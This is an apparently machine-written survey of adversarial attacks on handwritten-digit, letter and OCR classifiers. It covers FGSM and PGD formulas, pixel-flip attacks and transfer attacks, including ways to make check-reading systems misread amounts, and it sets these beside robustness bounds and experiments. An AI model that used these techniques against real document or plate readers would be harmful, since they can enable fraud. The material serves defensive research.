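# Adversarial robustness of visual symbol recognition: handwritten characters, printed text and icons

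## How machines read symbols and how they are attacked

Visual symbol recognition means identifying which character, icon or sign an image shows. Software does this when it reads photographed checks, licence plates in roadside camera images and scanned invoices. It chooses from a fixed list, such as ten digits, 26 letters or a few dozen road signs. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which its choices stay correct when someone deliberately alters the image to cause an error.

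Research on attacking symbol recognition grew out of work on general image recognition. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a small alteration, often too small to see, can change a neural network's answer. Handwritten digits soon became a standard test bed because the images are small and experiments on them need little computation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, made a digit-reading network mistake a digit for any other they chose 97.10% of the time, changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels.

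### From pixels to a label

A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels reaches the classifier as a list of 784 numbers, each between 0 and 1 (full ink). The classifier is usually a neural network. It passes the numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps, and ends with one raw score per class, which researchers call a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

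$$f_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{i} e^{z_i}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability. If a scrawled 7 gets a logit of 4 for "7", 3 for "1" and very low logits for everything else, the probabilities are 73% for "7" and 27% for "1", so the label is "7".

Developers train the network by adjusting its weights on labelled examples to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from a training target. The usual target is a one-hot encoding, with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other. *JMA* (2024), a paper on targeted attacks, explains that with this target the standard cross-entropy loss simplifies to $-\log f_y(x)$, which depends only on $f_y(x)$, the probability the network gives to the right class $y$. A network that gives 60% to the correct "7" has a loss of 0.51 whether the other 40% goes to "1", which looks like a 7, or to "8", which doesn't.

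Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Modifying the one-hot encoding technique can enhance the adversarial robustness* that labels have structure and some errors are worse than others. One-hot targets ignore these differences, which they argue makes adversarial examples more harmful, especially in symbol recognition. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) makes a related argument that a feature shared by two classes still helps to separate both from the rest, and that softened targets, which put some weight on the wrong classes, preserve more of these features than one-hot targets do. For example, the upper loop of an 8 or a 9 would not distinguish the two from each other, but it would rule out 1 and 7.

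### The reading pipeline

Few working systems receive a single cropped symbol. Optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of images of text into strings of characters, usually runs in stages. The software finds the text on the page, cuts it out and binarises it, turning grey or colour into pure black and white. A recogniser then reads the result, and a last stage compares the reading with known information, such as a dictionary.

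The last stage catches only some errors. A dictionary will correct "hcuse" but accept "horse" where the page has "house". No dictionary applies to licence plates, so a plate with one wrong character still looks plausible. Bank checks have a safeguard because the payer writes the amount twice, in digits and in words. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, describe check software that reads the two amounts with two independent models. The software flags the check if the readings disagree or if either model has low confidence. An attacker who wants 900 instead of 100 therefore has to make both models read the same wrong amount.

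### What counts as an attack

In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input built to make a model answer wrongly. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write this as $f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x^*)$, where $f$ is the model and $\mathcal{O}$ is an "oracle" that returns the true label, in practice a group of people. This definition is hard to apply because people would have to label every altered image. Researchers therefore start from an image that the model reads correctly, allow changes up to a perturbation budget ε, and assume that no change within the budget alters the true label. Under that assumption, any altered image that changes the model's answer has caused an error and is called a sensitivity example. If the assumption fails, people may see a new symbol in an altered image while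 the model repeats its old answer, and such an image is called an invariance example.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes these attacks as evasion, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model without interfering with its training. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals, including its weights, and can compute how each pixel affects the loss. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the output, which may be the full list of probabilities or just a label. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. An attacker can train a substitute on the target's outputs, use white-box methods to attack the substitute, and send the resulting images to the real system.

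Attacks can also be untargeted, where any wrong answer counts as success, or targeted, where the model must give a wrong answer chosen in advance. Carlini and Wagner report targeted results for a random wrong class, the easiest one to reach and the hardest. If it is easier to make a model confuse similar symbols, the easiest and hardest results should differ widely for letters and digits.

An attack's success rate depends on its goal, the allowed size of the alterations and the starting images, so two rates are comparable only if all three match. *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks* (2020) uses the common definition, the fraction of altered images that the model misclassifies when every alteration has the same size. Papernot and colleagues report a rate of 97.10%, but they count an attack as successful only if the model outputs the digit the attacker chose, which is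 harder to achieve than any misclassification.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still reads correctly under attack, and it depends heavily on the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a digit network to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. It read 98.8% of untouched digits correctly, 95.6% after a one-step attack, 93.2% after a 40-step attack, and 89.3% when the attack took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. The last figure is the one to quote, but even that is an upper bound, because a better attack might lower it and only a mathematical proof could rule that out.

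### Three ways to measure a change

Budgets need a unit, and studies of images mostly use one of three. The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two images, that is, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The same 28 by 28 image gives very different readings on the three scales:

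| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel flipped between white and black | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 pixels flipped | 20 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Every pixel shifted by 0.01 | 784 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Every pixel shifted by 0.3 | 784 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| Every pixel flipped | 784 | 28 | 1 |

The early digit attack changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels in an image, or about 32 pixels. A common ℓ∞ budget on digits is 0.3, which is large compared with the 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.03, that Mądry and colleagues allowed on colour photographs. They also point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could read.

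In a pure black-and-white image, each pixel either flips or stays the same, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1 for any change and the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the number of flipped pixels. The sensible attack budget is therefore the number of flipped pixels, k, which is the ℓ0 distance. None of these three distances measures how different two images look to a person, as Carlini and Wagner concede.

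### Following the gradient

The standard white-box attacks reuse the machinery of training. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

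$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the true label, and $\nabla_x J$ the gradient, a list with one entry per pixel. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so the value of every pixel with a non-zero entry increases or decreases by exactly ε.

A made-up classifier for three-pixel images illustrates the step. The pixels are the upper stem, the lower stem and the foot of a letter, so a perfect L is (1, 1, 1) and a perfect I is (1, 1, 0). The classifier computes $s = -2x_1 - 2x_2 + 5x_3$ and outputs L if $s$ is positive and I if it is negative, with the probability of L equal to $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A slightly pale L, (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), has a score of 0.8, which gives L a probability of 69%. The gradient of the loss is (0.62, 0.62, −1.55), and its signs are (+, +, −). With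 ε = 0.2, the attacked image is (1, 1, 0.6). Its score is −2 − 2 + 3 = −1, so the probability of L drops to 27% and the classifier outputs I, even though the foot is still clearly visible.

The foot contributed −1.0 to the change in score and the two stem pixels −0.4 each. These contributions add up because the attack chooses the sign of every pixel change to push the score the same way. In a linear model with $n$ pixels and an average weight of size $m$, changing each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in this way moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$, so many tiny changes add up to a big one, whereas random noise of the same size largely cancels out. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the shift is 196 times the average weight size. Goodfellow and colleagues offer this accumulation as their main explanation of adversarial examples. At ε = 0.25, their simplest digit classifier misread 99.9% of the attacked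 test images, and a stronger network misread 89.4%.

One step is exact for a linear model, where the signs of the gradient never change. In a deep network they do change as the image moves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps of size α and recomputed the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

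Clipping moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit and keeps all values within the valid range. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen wrong class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that class.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, uses the same update with a more general correction:

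$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\big)$$

$S$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ moves the image to the nearest allowed one. For an ℓ∞ budget, this is the same as clipping. In practice, PGD adds a random starting point inside the budget, often with several restarts. On digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. They also restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses hardly varied. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which is why PGD became the standard attack for measuring robustness. The conjecture is based on experiments and doesn't cover attacks that search in other ways.

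### The datasets

Most controlled experiments draw on four image collections. MNIST (1998) holds 70,000 handwritten digits as grey images of 28 by 28 pixels. *EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) extends the same format to handwritten letters, with 814,255 characters in its full version. *Arabic Handwritten Characters Dataset* (El-Sawy, Loey and EL-Bakry, 2017) released AHCD, a set of 16,800 handwritten characters of the Arabic alphabet, in which several letters share one body and differ only in their dots. CIFAR-10, the usual comparison, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.

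### Four proposed differences between symbols and objects

Writers on the subject state or assume several reasons why symbols should behave differently from photographs under attack. The four below are all plausible, but each needs evidence.

Convention determines the classes in symbol recognition. *Toward Defensive Letter Design* (Kataoka, Kimura and Uchida, 2023) calls letters artificial symbols that humans design for humans, unlike pandas and cars. If that difference matters, a defender has an option that photographs do not offer, which is to change the symbol itself, as the designers of machine-readable typefaces did in the 1960s. Convention also decides what counts as an error, because the drawn shape (the glyph) does not settle whether reading "c" for "C" is a mistake. Cohen and colleagues, following NIST, offer a version of their data that merges the upper and lower case of 15 letters,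 including C, O and S, because the two forms look so alike.

A second proposal is that a symbol's meaning depends on a few strokes. Tramèr and colleagues turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, under 3% of the image. Small changes would then be more dangerous for symbols than for objects, because few strokes matter and an attacker knows where they are. The opposite prediction is also reasonable, because a classifier that relied only on those strokes could ignore the rest of the image, and with it many of the changes available to an attacker.

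Character images also contain very little grey. Goodfellow and colleagues describe MNIST pixels as roughly "ink" or "no ink", and the grey levels in EMNIST come from blurring and shrinking scans that were originally black and white. Rounding each pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1 would therefore erase many small perturbations. In the three-pixel example, it turns (1, 1, 0.6) back into (1, 1, 1), and the answer returns to L. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can flip whole pixels instead, and Balkanski and colleagues built their attack for that case. Such flips are harder to hide than faint grey noise, so rounding may do more to make attacks visible than to prevent them.

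The last claim is that another valid symbol usually lies close by. Kataoka and colleagues found that attacked letters mostly turn into letters of similar shape, but Kurakin and colleagues describe the classes of both MNIST and CIFAR-10 as highly distinct. If the claim holds, it undermines the assumption that a small change preserves the true label, on which every perturbation budget rests. In the three-pixel alphabet, this assumption fails completely once the image is pure black and white. A clean L allows three single-pixel flips. Only the flip that removes the foot changes the classifier's answer, and it turns the L into a valid I.

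## Theory: the distance between one symbol and another

On a grid five pixels wide and seven high, a capital E and a capital F differ only in the bottom row, where the E has a full bar and the F has only the end of its stem. In the drawing below, "#" is black, "." is white and "+" is grey at 0.5.

```
  E        F      midpoint
#####    #####    #####
#....    #....    #....
#....    #....    #....
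####.    ####.    ####.
#....    #....    #....
#....    #....    #....
#####    #....    #++++
```

Flipping four pixels turns the E into the F, so their ℓ0 distance is 4, their ℓ2 distance is √4 = 2 and their ℓ∞ distance is 1. The midpoint image differs from each letter by 0.5 in four pixels, which puts it at ℓ∞ distance 0.5 and ℓ2 distance 1 from both, half the distance between the letters. An attacker allowed to move either distance can start from the E or the F and produce this same image. The classifier gives the image one label, which is wrong for at least one of the two letters. If the attacker can only flip whole pixels, a midpoint image keeps two of the four pixels and is two flips from each letter.

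If any two images with different labels are a distance $d$ apart and the attacker's budget is at least $d/2$, no classifier can be right on both under attack.

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) show in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* that answering with probabilities doesn't help. Let $q_E$ be the lowest probability that a classifier gives to "E" on any image the attacker can reach from the E, and define $q_F$ in the same way. The midpoint is reachable from both letters, and its probabilities for "E" and "F" add up to at most 1, so $q_E + q_F \le 1$. If the two letters are equally common, the lowest achievable cross-entropy loss comes from answering 50% E and 50% F, which gives a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on either letter. No classifier can therefore match one-hot targets for both letters under attack, since that would require $q_E =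 q_F = 1$.

Any two different black-and-white glyphs are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so the limit for this distance doesn't depend on their shapes. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn every glyph into the same grey square, so with 26 equally common letters the best classifier is right 1 time in 26. Photographs have the same limit because their pixel values also run from 0 to 1.

If an attacker can only move images by less than half the smallest distance between classes, there is a classifier that always labels them correctly. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data $r$-separated if any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Their classifier measures the distance from the input to the closest member of each class and outputs the closest class. If an attacker moves an image by less than $r$, it is still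 less than $r$ from its own class and more than $2r - r = r$ from every other class, so the output is still correct. For the E and the F, this classifier is correct after any single pixel flip or any grey noise below 0.5 per pixel. But it requires every possible member of each class, and a training set contains only some of them.

### Measured distances between classes

In four datasets, Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. Two datasets contain digits, MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and two contain objects, CIFAR-10 and a nine-class subset of ImageNet (a large photograph collection). They left out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from SVHN and ImageNet.

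| Dataset | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training | Average distance, training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.990 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.264 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.479 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.492 |

Half the distance of 0.737 is about 0.37, so there is a classifier that reads every MNIST training image correctly under any smaller perturbation budget, including the usual 0.3. Yang and colleagues compare the distance with a budget of 0.1, which makes the margin look larger than it is at 0.3.

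MNIST and SVHN have the same ten classes, but the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes is almost eight times as large in MNIST. The ℓ∞ distance evidently depends much more on the contrast between ink and paper than on the shapes of the digits. The average distance to the nearest image with a different label also changed little when Yang and colleagues assigned the MNIST labels at random. It fell only from 0.990 to 0.902, even though the nearest such image was often another image of the same digit. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) rejects the ℓ∞ distance as a measure of class separation for this reason and uses ℓ2 instead.

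In ℓ2 distance the order reverses, and digits lie closer together than objects. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification…* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports the average distance from the images of each class to the nearest image of another class. For MNIST it ranges from 4.33 for the digit 1 to 7.07 for 0, and for the classes of CIFAR-10 it ranges from 8.22 to 10.91. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) and an MNIST image has only 784, so differences can add up to a larger total in CIFAR-10. Dividing each distance by the square root of the number of values gives an average of 0.21 for MNIST and 0.17 for CIFAR-10, which puts the digits further apart again. Because the order depends on the unit of distance, it is hard to defend any general claim that symbols lie closer together than objects.

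Dai and colleagues computed the lowest possible error under attack for every pair of classes. At an ℓ2 budget of 3, the pairs 4–9 and 7–9 had far higher unavoidable error than any other pair of digits. In CIFAR-10, at a budget of 4, the worst pair was bird–deer, followed by bird–frog and frog–deer. Both datasets therefore have a few close pairs, but seemingly for different reasons. For digits, plain pixel distance picks out some of the pairs that people find similar, such as 4 and 9. Birds and deer don't look alike to people, and their photographs are probably close because they share backgrounds.

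### The errors that no classifier can avoid

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used the half-distance argument to calculate a lower bound on classification error. They took 2,000 images of a 3 and 2,000 of a 7 from MNIST and linked every 3 to every 7 within twice the attacker's budget. They looked for the largest set of linked pairs that uses no image twice. Under attack, any classifier must misclassify at least one image in each of these pairs. They also proved that some classifier achieves this minimum, so the bound is exact for these images. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the bound stayed at almost zero until the budget reached 0.5, where no classifier could exceed 50% accuracy.

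Dai and colleagues extended the method to more than two classes. For the digits 1, 4 and 7, the lowest possible error rates under an ℓ2 attacker are:

| ℓ2 budget | Full training set | First 1,000 training images per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% |
| 3 | 10.98% | 8.77% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% |
| 4 | not computed | 40.83% |

With three classes, images can conflict in pairs or all three at once. Suppose that an E, an F and an L are equally common. If the attacker can alter any two of them into the same picture, but never all three, the best classifier splits its answer between two letters for each shared picture and is wrong half the time. If all three can be altered into the same picture, the error rises to two thirds. Dai and colleagues found that including these three-way conflicts changed the bound for three-class problems only once the error was above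 40%. At realistic budgets it is therefore enough to compare symbols two at a time, which makes it easier to protect confusable pairs.

Trained models do much worse than these limits. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, where the geometry forces almost no errors, the best certified MNIST model that Dai and colleagues found had an error rate of 44%. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also describes minimum risks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 below those the best defences achieved. By 2025, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* had extended such bounds beyond error counts, but these bounds only put an upper limit on robustness. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* found that rounding MNIST to black and white increased the ℓ2 distance between classes, and that distance and robust accuracy rose together across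 several altered versions of the data. It also found counterexamples, so distance can't fully explain robustness.

### When the distance and the label disagree

All of these bounds assume that an image keeps its dataset label wherever the attacker moves it within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues drop that assumption. The oracle $\mathcal{O}$, their stand-in for human judgement, can also answer ⊥, meaning that nobody could say what an image shows. The two kinds of adversarial example then have exact definitions. If the classifier $f$ reads an image $x$ correctly, an altered image $x^*$ with $\|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$ is

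- a sensitivity example if $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$, on the assumption that $\mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x)$;
- an invariance example if $f(x^*) = f(x)$ although $\mathcal{O}(x^*)$ is a different class, and not ⊥.

The budget matters in the definition of an invariance example because, without it, any ordinary 3 that the model misreads as an 8 would count as a successful attack on every 8 in the dataset.

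The size of the smallest change that gives an image $x$ with label $y$ a new valid label is

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

For the E on the small grid, $\varepsilon^*$ is at most 4 pixel flips, since four flips turn it into a perfect F. It may be less, because people might read an F even when a small part of the bottom bar is left.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, gives two simple cases of excessive invariance. In the first, a classifier labels everything "E", so it has no sensitivity examples, but every F is an invariance example. The second is closer to real document software. A classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white ignores most faint noise, as the previous section described. But if the missing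 bar is drawn onto an F in grey at 0.49, a person sees a slightly pale E, while the rounding erases the bar and the classifier still labels the image "F". The paper shows a 1 and a 4 that become identical after rounding.

They also show that a nearly perfect classifier can have both weaknesses, each on a different class. Their classifier has to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 in 500 dimensions, but it computes the radius from only 490 of the coordinates. An attacker can shift part of an outer point's length into the 10 unused coordinates, and the classifier then labels the point as inner although it is still on the outer sphere. An attacker can also add length to an inner point in those coordinates, which moves it to the outer sphere while the classifier still labels it as inner. The reverse attacks fail because leaving out coordinates can only make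 the computed radius too small. Testing only for sensitivity would therefore have found no weakness on the inner sphere.

### Why a fixed budget fails

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every image with the same label as $x$ is closer to $x$ than every image with a different label. Pixel distances do not meet this condition even on the small grid. If we add a blank column on the right and shift the E one pixel into it, people still read an E, but 14 pixels change, two in each of the seven rows. Changing the original E to an F flips only four pixels. The ℓ2 distance also places the F closer, at 2 compared with 3.7 for the shifted E, and the ℓ∞ distance is 1 in both cases.

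Suppose a developer trains a model so that its answer never changes within $k$ flips of the original E, and that people see an F only when the whole bar is gone. If $k$ is 3 or less, the guarantee doesn't reach the shifted E, and the model may misread it. If $k$ is 4 or more, the guarantee covers the F, and the model must label it an E. Between 4 and 13, both problems can occur. The same argument applies whenever the distance is misaligned at $x$, because some image with the same label as $x$ then lies beyond $\varepsilon^*(x)$. A budget below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ leaves that image unprotected, and a larger one covers an image with a different label.

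If the guarantee covers the F, the model must get it wrong, but it only might get the shifted E wrong. A developer can add shifted letters to the training data, and the model may then read them correctly without any guarantee based on distance. People avoid both errors, so the argument can't rule out a model that does too. It does show that a single pixel budget can't be the complete definition of robustness. Giving each image its own budget, just under $\varepsilon^*(x)$, would remove the invariance examples but would still leave the shifted E outside its budget.

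Lemma 4 of Tramèr and colleagues limits how much a better distance can help, because building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that agrees with the oracle everywhere. Given an aligned distance, a classifier can store one example of each class and label any new image by the nearest stored example. Every image of the right class is closer than any image of a wrong class, so the label is always right, and 26 stored letters would be enough to read any handwriting. Conversely, a perfect classifier $f$ gives an aligned distance that is 0 if $f(x) = f(x')$ and 1 otherwise.

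The lemma is weaker than it may sound. It concerns alignment over all possible images, including pairs that have almost nothing in common, whereas a useful budget needs a distance that is aligned only near real symbols. It also leaves open how good an imperfect distance can be. For example, a distance that ignored small shifts would already place the moved E closer than the F. For print in a single typeface at a fixed size, near-perfect classification is not a very demanding standard. The proof also shows that alignment alone isn't enough, since its 0-or-1 distance cannot represent a small change and would be useless as a budget.

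### Overly robust features

If a large budget forces a model to misread valid symbols, its accuracy on ordinary test images should fall. This would happen with the E and F if the training data contained both clean letters, because the half-distance argument shows that no model can be robust to even two flips on both. Training against an excessive budget can succeed only if the data has gaps that exclude the images whose labels change. Tramèr and colleagues argue that MNIST has such gaps because its digits are centred and straightened. Even an infinitely large dataset collected the same way might not contain their invariance examples.

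They explain how a model can exploit these gaps with a small mathematical model. A hidden value $z$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each image consists of $d+2$ numbers, or features:

$$x_1 = \frac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} +z & \text{with probability } \frac{1+1/k}{2} \\ -z & \text{with probability } \frac{1-1/k}{2}\end{cases}, \qquad x_3, \dots, x_{d+2} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{d}},\, k\right)$$

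Here $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal distribution with the given mean and variance, and $k$ (no longer a number of pixels) sets the noise level. The true label is the sign of $x_1$, which represents the deciding stroke. In the real world, $k$ is large. At $k = 100$, $x_2$ matches the label only 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless. Collecting and cleaning a dataset lowers $k$ to $1 + \alpha$ for some small $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.02$, $x_2$ matches the label 99% of the time. The model also includes a small share $\delta$ of wrong labels, so that a classifier can't simply learn the true rule.

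Two classifiers trained on the tidy data fail in opposite ways. The one with the highest ordinary accuracy uses all the features, including the $d$ weak ones, and agrees with the oracle at least $1-\delta$ of the time. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ can reverse its answer every time. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same accumulation of tiny changes.

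The other classifier looks only at the sign of $x_2$. Leaving aside the wrong labels, its accuracy is at least $1 - \alpha/2$, even against an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99, because no change smaller than 1 can reverse the sign of a feature that is always +1 or −1. This is an excellent defence by the usual measure, but the classifier can miss a change in the true label. For example, if an image has $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 1$, subtracting 0.99 from $x_1$ makes it −0.49, which flips the true label but leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. An attacker can do this to every image that the classifier classifies correctly. Tramèr and colleagues call a feature like $x_2$ overly robust because it predicts the label in the dataset but can stay the same when the true label changes.

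The construction proves only that such data can exist. The best evidence that MNIST resembles it is a model by Zhang and colleagues, which is proven to classify at least 87% of the test set correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. People read many images changed by that much as different digits, so the model must rely on features that can stay the same when the digit changes. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that one such feature may be the number of pixels above 0.5. This number should have little to do with whether an image is an 8 in general, but in MNIST it is a fairly good sign of one.

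In the toy model, randomising $x_2$ during training solves the problem by leaving $x_1$ as the only reliable feature. The equivalent for images is to train on rotated and shifted copies, which reduced the problem on MNIST but did not remove it.

### Why dataset distances overstate the safety margin

The distance from one dataset image to the nearest image of another class is an upper limit on $\varepsilon^*$, and often a loose one, partly because larger samples contain closer neighbours. For the digits 1, 4 and 7 at a budget of 3, the unavoidable error rises from 8.77% with 1,000 images per digit to 10.98% with the full training set, which is about six times as large. A dataset larger than MNIST would presumably contain even closer neighbours.

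An attacker can also use images that are not in any existing dataset. To find small alterations that change a digit's label, Tramèr and colleagues rotated the training digits by up to 20 degrees, shifted them by up to 6 pixels, slanted them and resized them, then searched for the nearest digit of another class. Each of these operations keeps the digit's identity but can bring it closer to a digit of another class.

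Even then, most pairs also differ in ways that don't affect the label. A 3 and an 8 may differ in a few stray pixels at the bottom as well as in the strokes that close the loops. Tramèr and colleagues grouped the changed pixels into clusters, tried every combination of clusters, and chose among the results using a generative model trained to score how plausible a digit looks. This halved the number of changed pixels on average. The alterations that changed people's answers modified a mean of 25.9 pixels, or 3.3% of the image.

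The gap is even wider for the ℓ∞ distance. No two MNIST training images with different labels are closer than 0.737, but people read some test digits as different digits after changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. For those digits, $\varepsilon^*$ is at most 0.3, so the standard MNIST budget of 0.3 includes images whose correct label has changed.

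## Experiments comparing digits with photographs of objects

Distances between classes limit what any classifier can achieve, but they don't show how quickly a trained network fails. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) trained the same networks on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs, then attacked both with the same budgets. The digit networks lost accuracy much more slowly, which seems to contradict the idea that symbols are especially easy to attack.

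### Allowing for different starting points

Networks read about 99% of MNIST digits correctly before any attack, but the best of these networks reached only about 80% on CIFAR-10. Comparing raw accuracy under attack would give the digits a head start, so Kunhardt and colleagues divide by the starting accuracy. If $f(\varepsilon)$ is the accuracy under an attack of size $\varepsilon$, their measure over the range from $\varepsilon_0$ to $\varepsilon_1$ is

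$$R = \frac{1}{f(\varepsilon_0)(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_0)} \int_{\varepsilon_0}^{\varepsilon_1} f(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon.$$

The integral is the area under the accuracy curve. $R$ is 1 if the attack never lowers accuracy, and close to 0 if nearly every image is misclassified across the whole range.

Suppose a network's accuracy is 90%, 60%, 30% and 0% at ε = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.135, and dividing by 0.9 × 0.3 gives $R = 0.5$. A second network starts at 60% and falls to 40%, 20% and 0%. Its area is 0.09, but its $R$ is also 0.5 because it loses the same share of its starting accuracy at each step.

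The measure doesn't correct for lucky guesses. That matters little here because both datasets have ten classes, so a random guess is right 10% of the time on either one. But Kunhardt and colleagues warn against comparing datasets with different numbers of classes, so an $R$ for 26 letters couldn't be compared directly with these values.

### Matched networks and blended images

The experiment used three architectures: LeNet, a small network originally designed for reading digits; ResNet50, a 50-layer network designed for photographs; and a fully connected network with a single hidden layer of 7,500 units. To use identical networks on both datasets, Kunhardt and colleagues enlarged the digits to 32 by 32 pixels and copied them into three colour channels. Because the random starting weights can affect the outcome, they drew 20 sets of weights per architecture and used the same sets for digits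 and objects. None of the networks was trained to resist attacks. They then attacked every network with the fast gradient sign method at nine values of ε from 0 to 0.3.

Digit images differ from photographs in how they look and in what the network has to recognise. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers averaged each digit image with a random photograph, pixel by pixel. They trained one group of networks to identify the digit in these blended images and another to identify the object. The table gives the mean $R$ after full training.

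| Network | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 objects | Blend, naming the digit | Blend, naming the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.097 | 0.239 | 0.087 |
| ResNet50 | 0.572 | 0.139 | 0.296 | 0.084 |
| Fully connected | 0.313 | 0.034 | 0.150 | 0.023 |

On the original images, $R$ was four to nine times as high for digits as for objects. The difference was statistically significant at every stage of training the researchers checked, except for ResNet50 after its first pass through the data. On the blended images, both groups of networks were given the same kind of picture, but $R$ was still roughly three to seven times as high for those that named the digit as for those that named the object. Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that the task itself affects robustness.

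They also conclude that the picture matters, because $R$ for naming digits fell by about half when a photograph was mixed in. They attribute the drop to the more complex image, but lower contrast may be a simpler explanation. Averaging halves the contrast of the digit, so a given ε is twice as large relative to the ink. If a half-contrast digit behaves like a normal digit under twice the budget, and accuracy is already very low at 0.3, $R$ should fall by about half, to 0.26 for LeNet, 0.29 for ResNet50 and 0.16 for the fully connected network. The measured values are close to these. Contrast may also explain part of the difference between the tasks, because a digit in the blend still goes from full ink to none, while an object often differs from its background by much less.

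The values for objects are close to the lowest that this method can produce. Even if accuracy dropped to zero at the smallest non-zero ε, 0.0125, the straight line from the starting point would give an $R$ of 0.021. At that ε, a change of only about 3 steps out of 255, the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 must already have lost at least two thirds of their accuracy. Over most of the range up to 0.3, the object networks being tested have therefore already failed.

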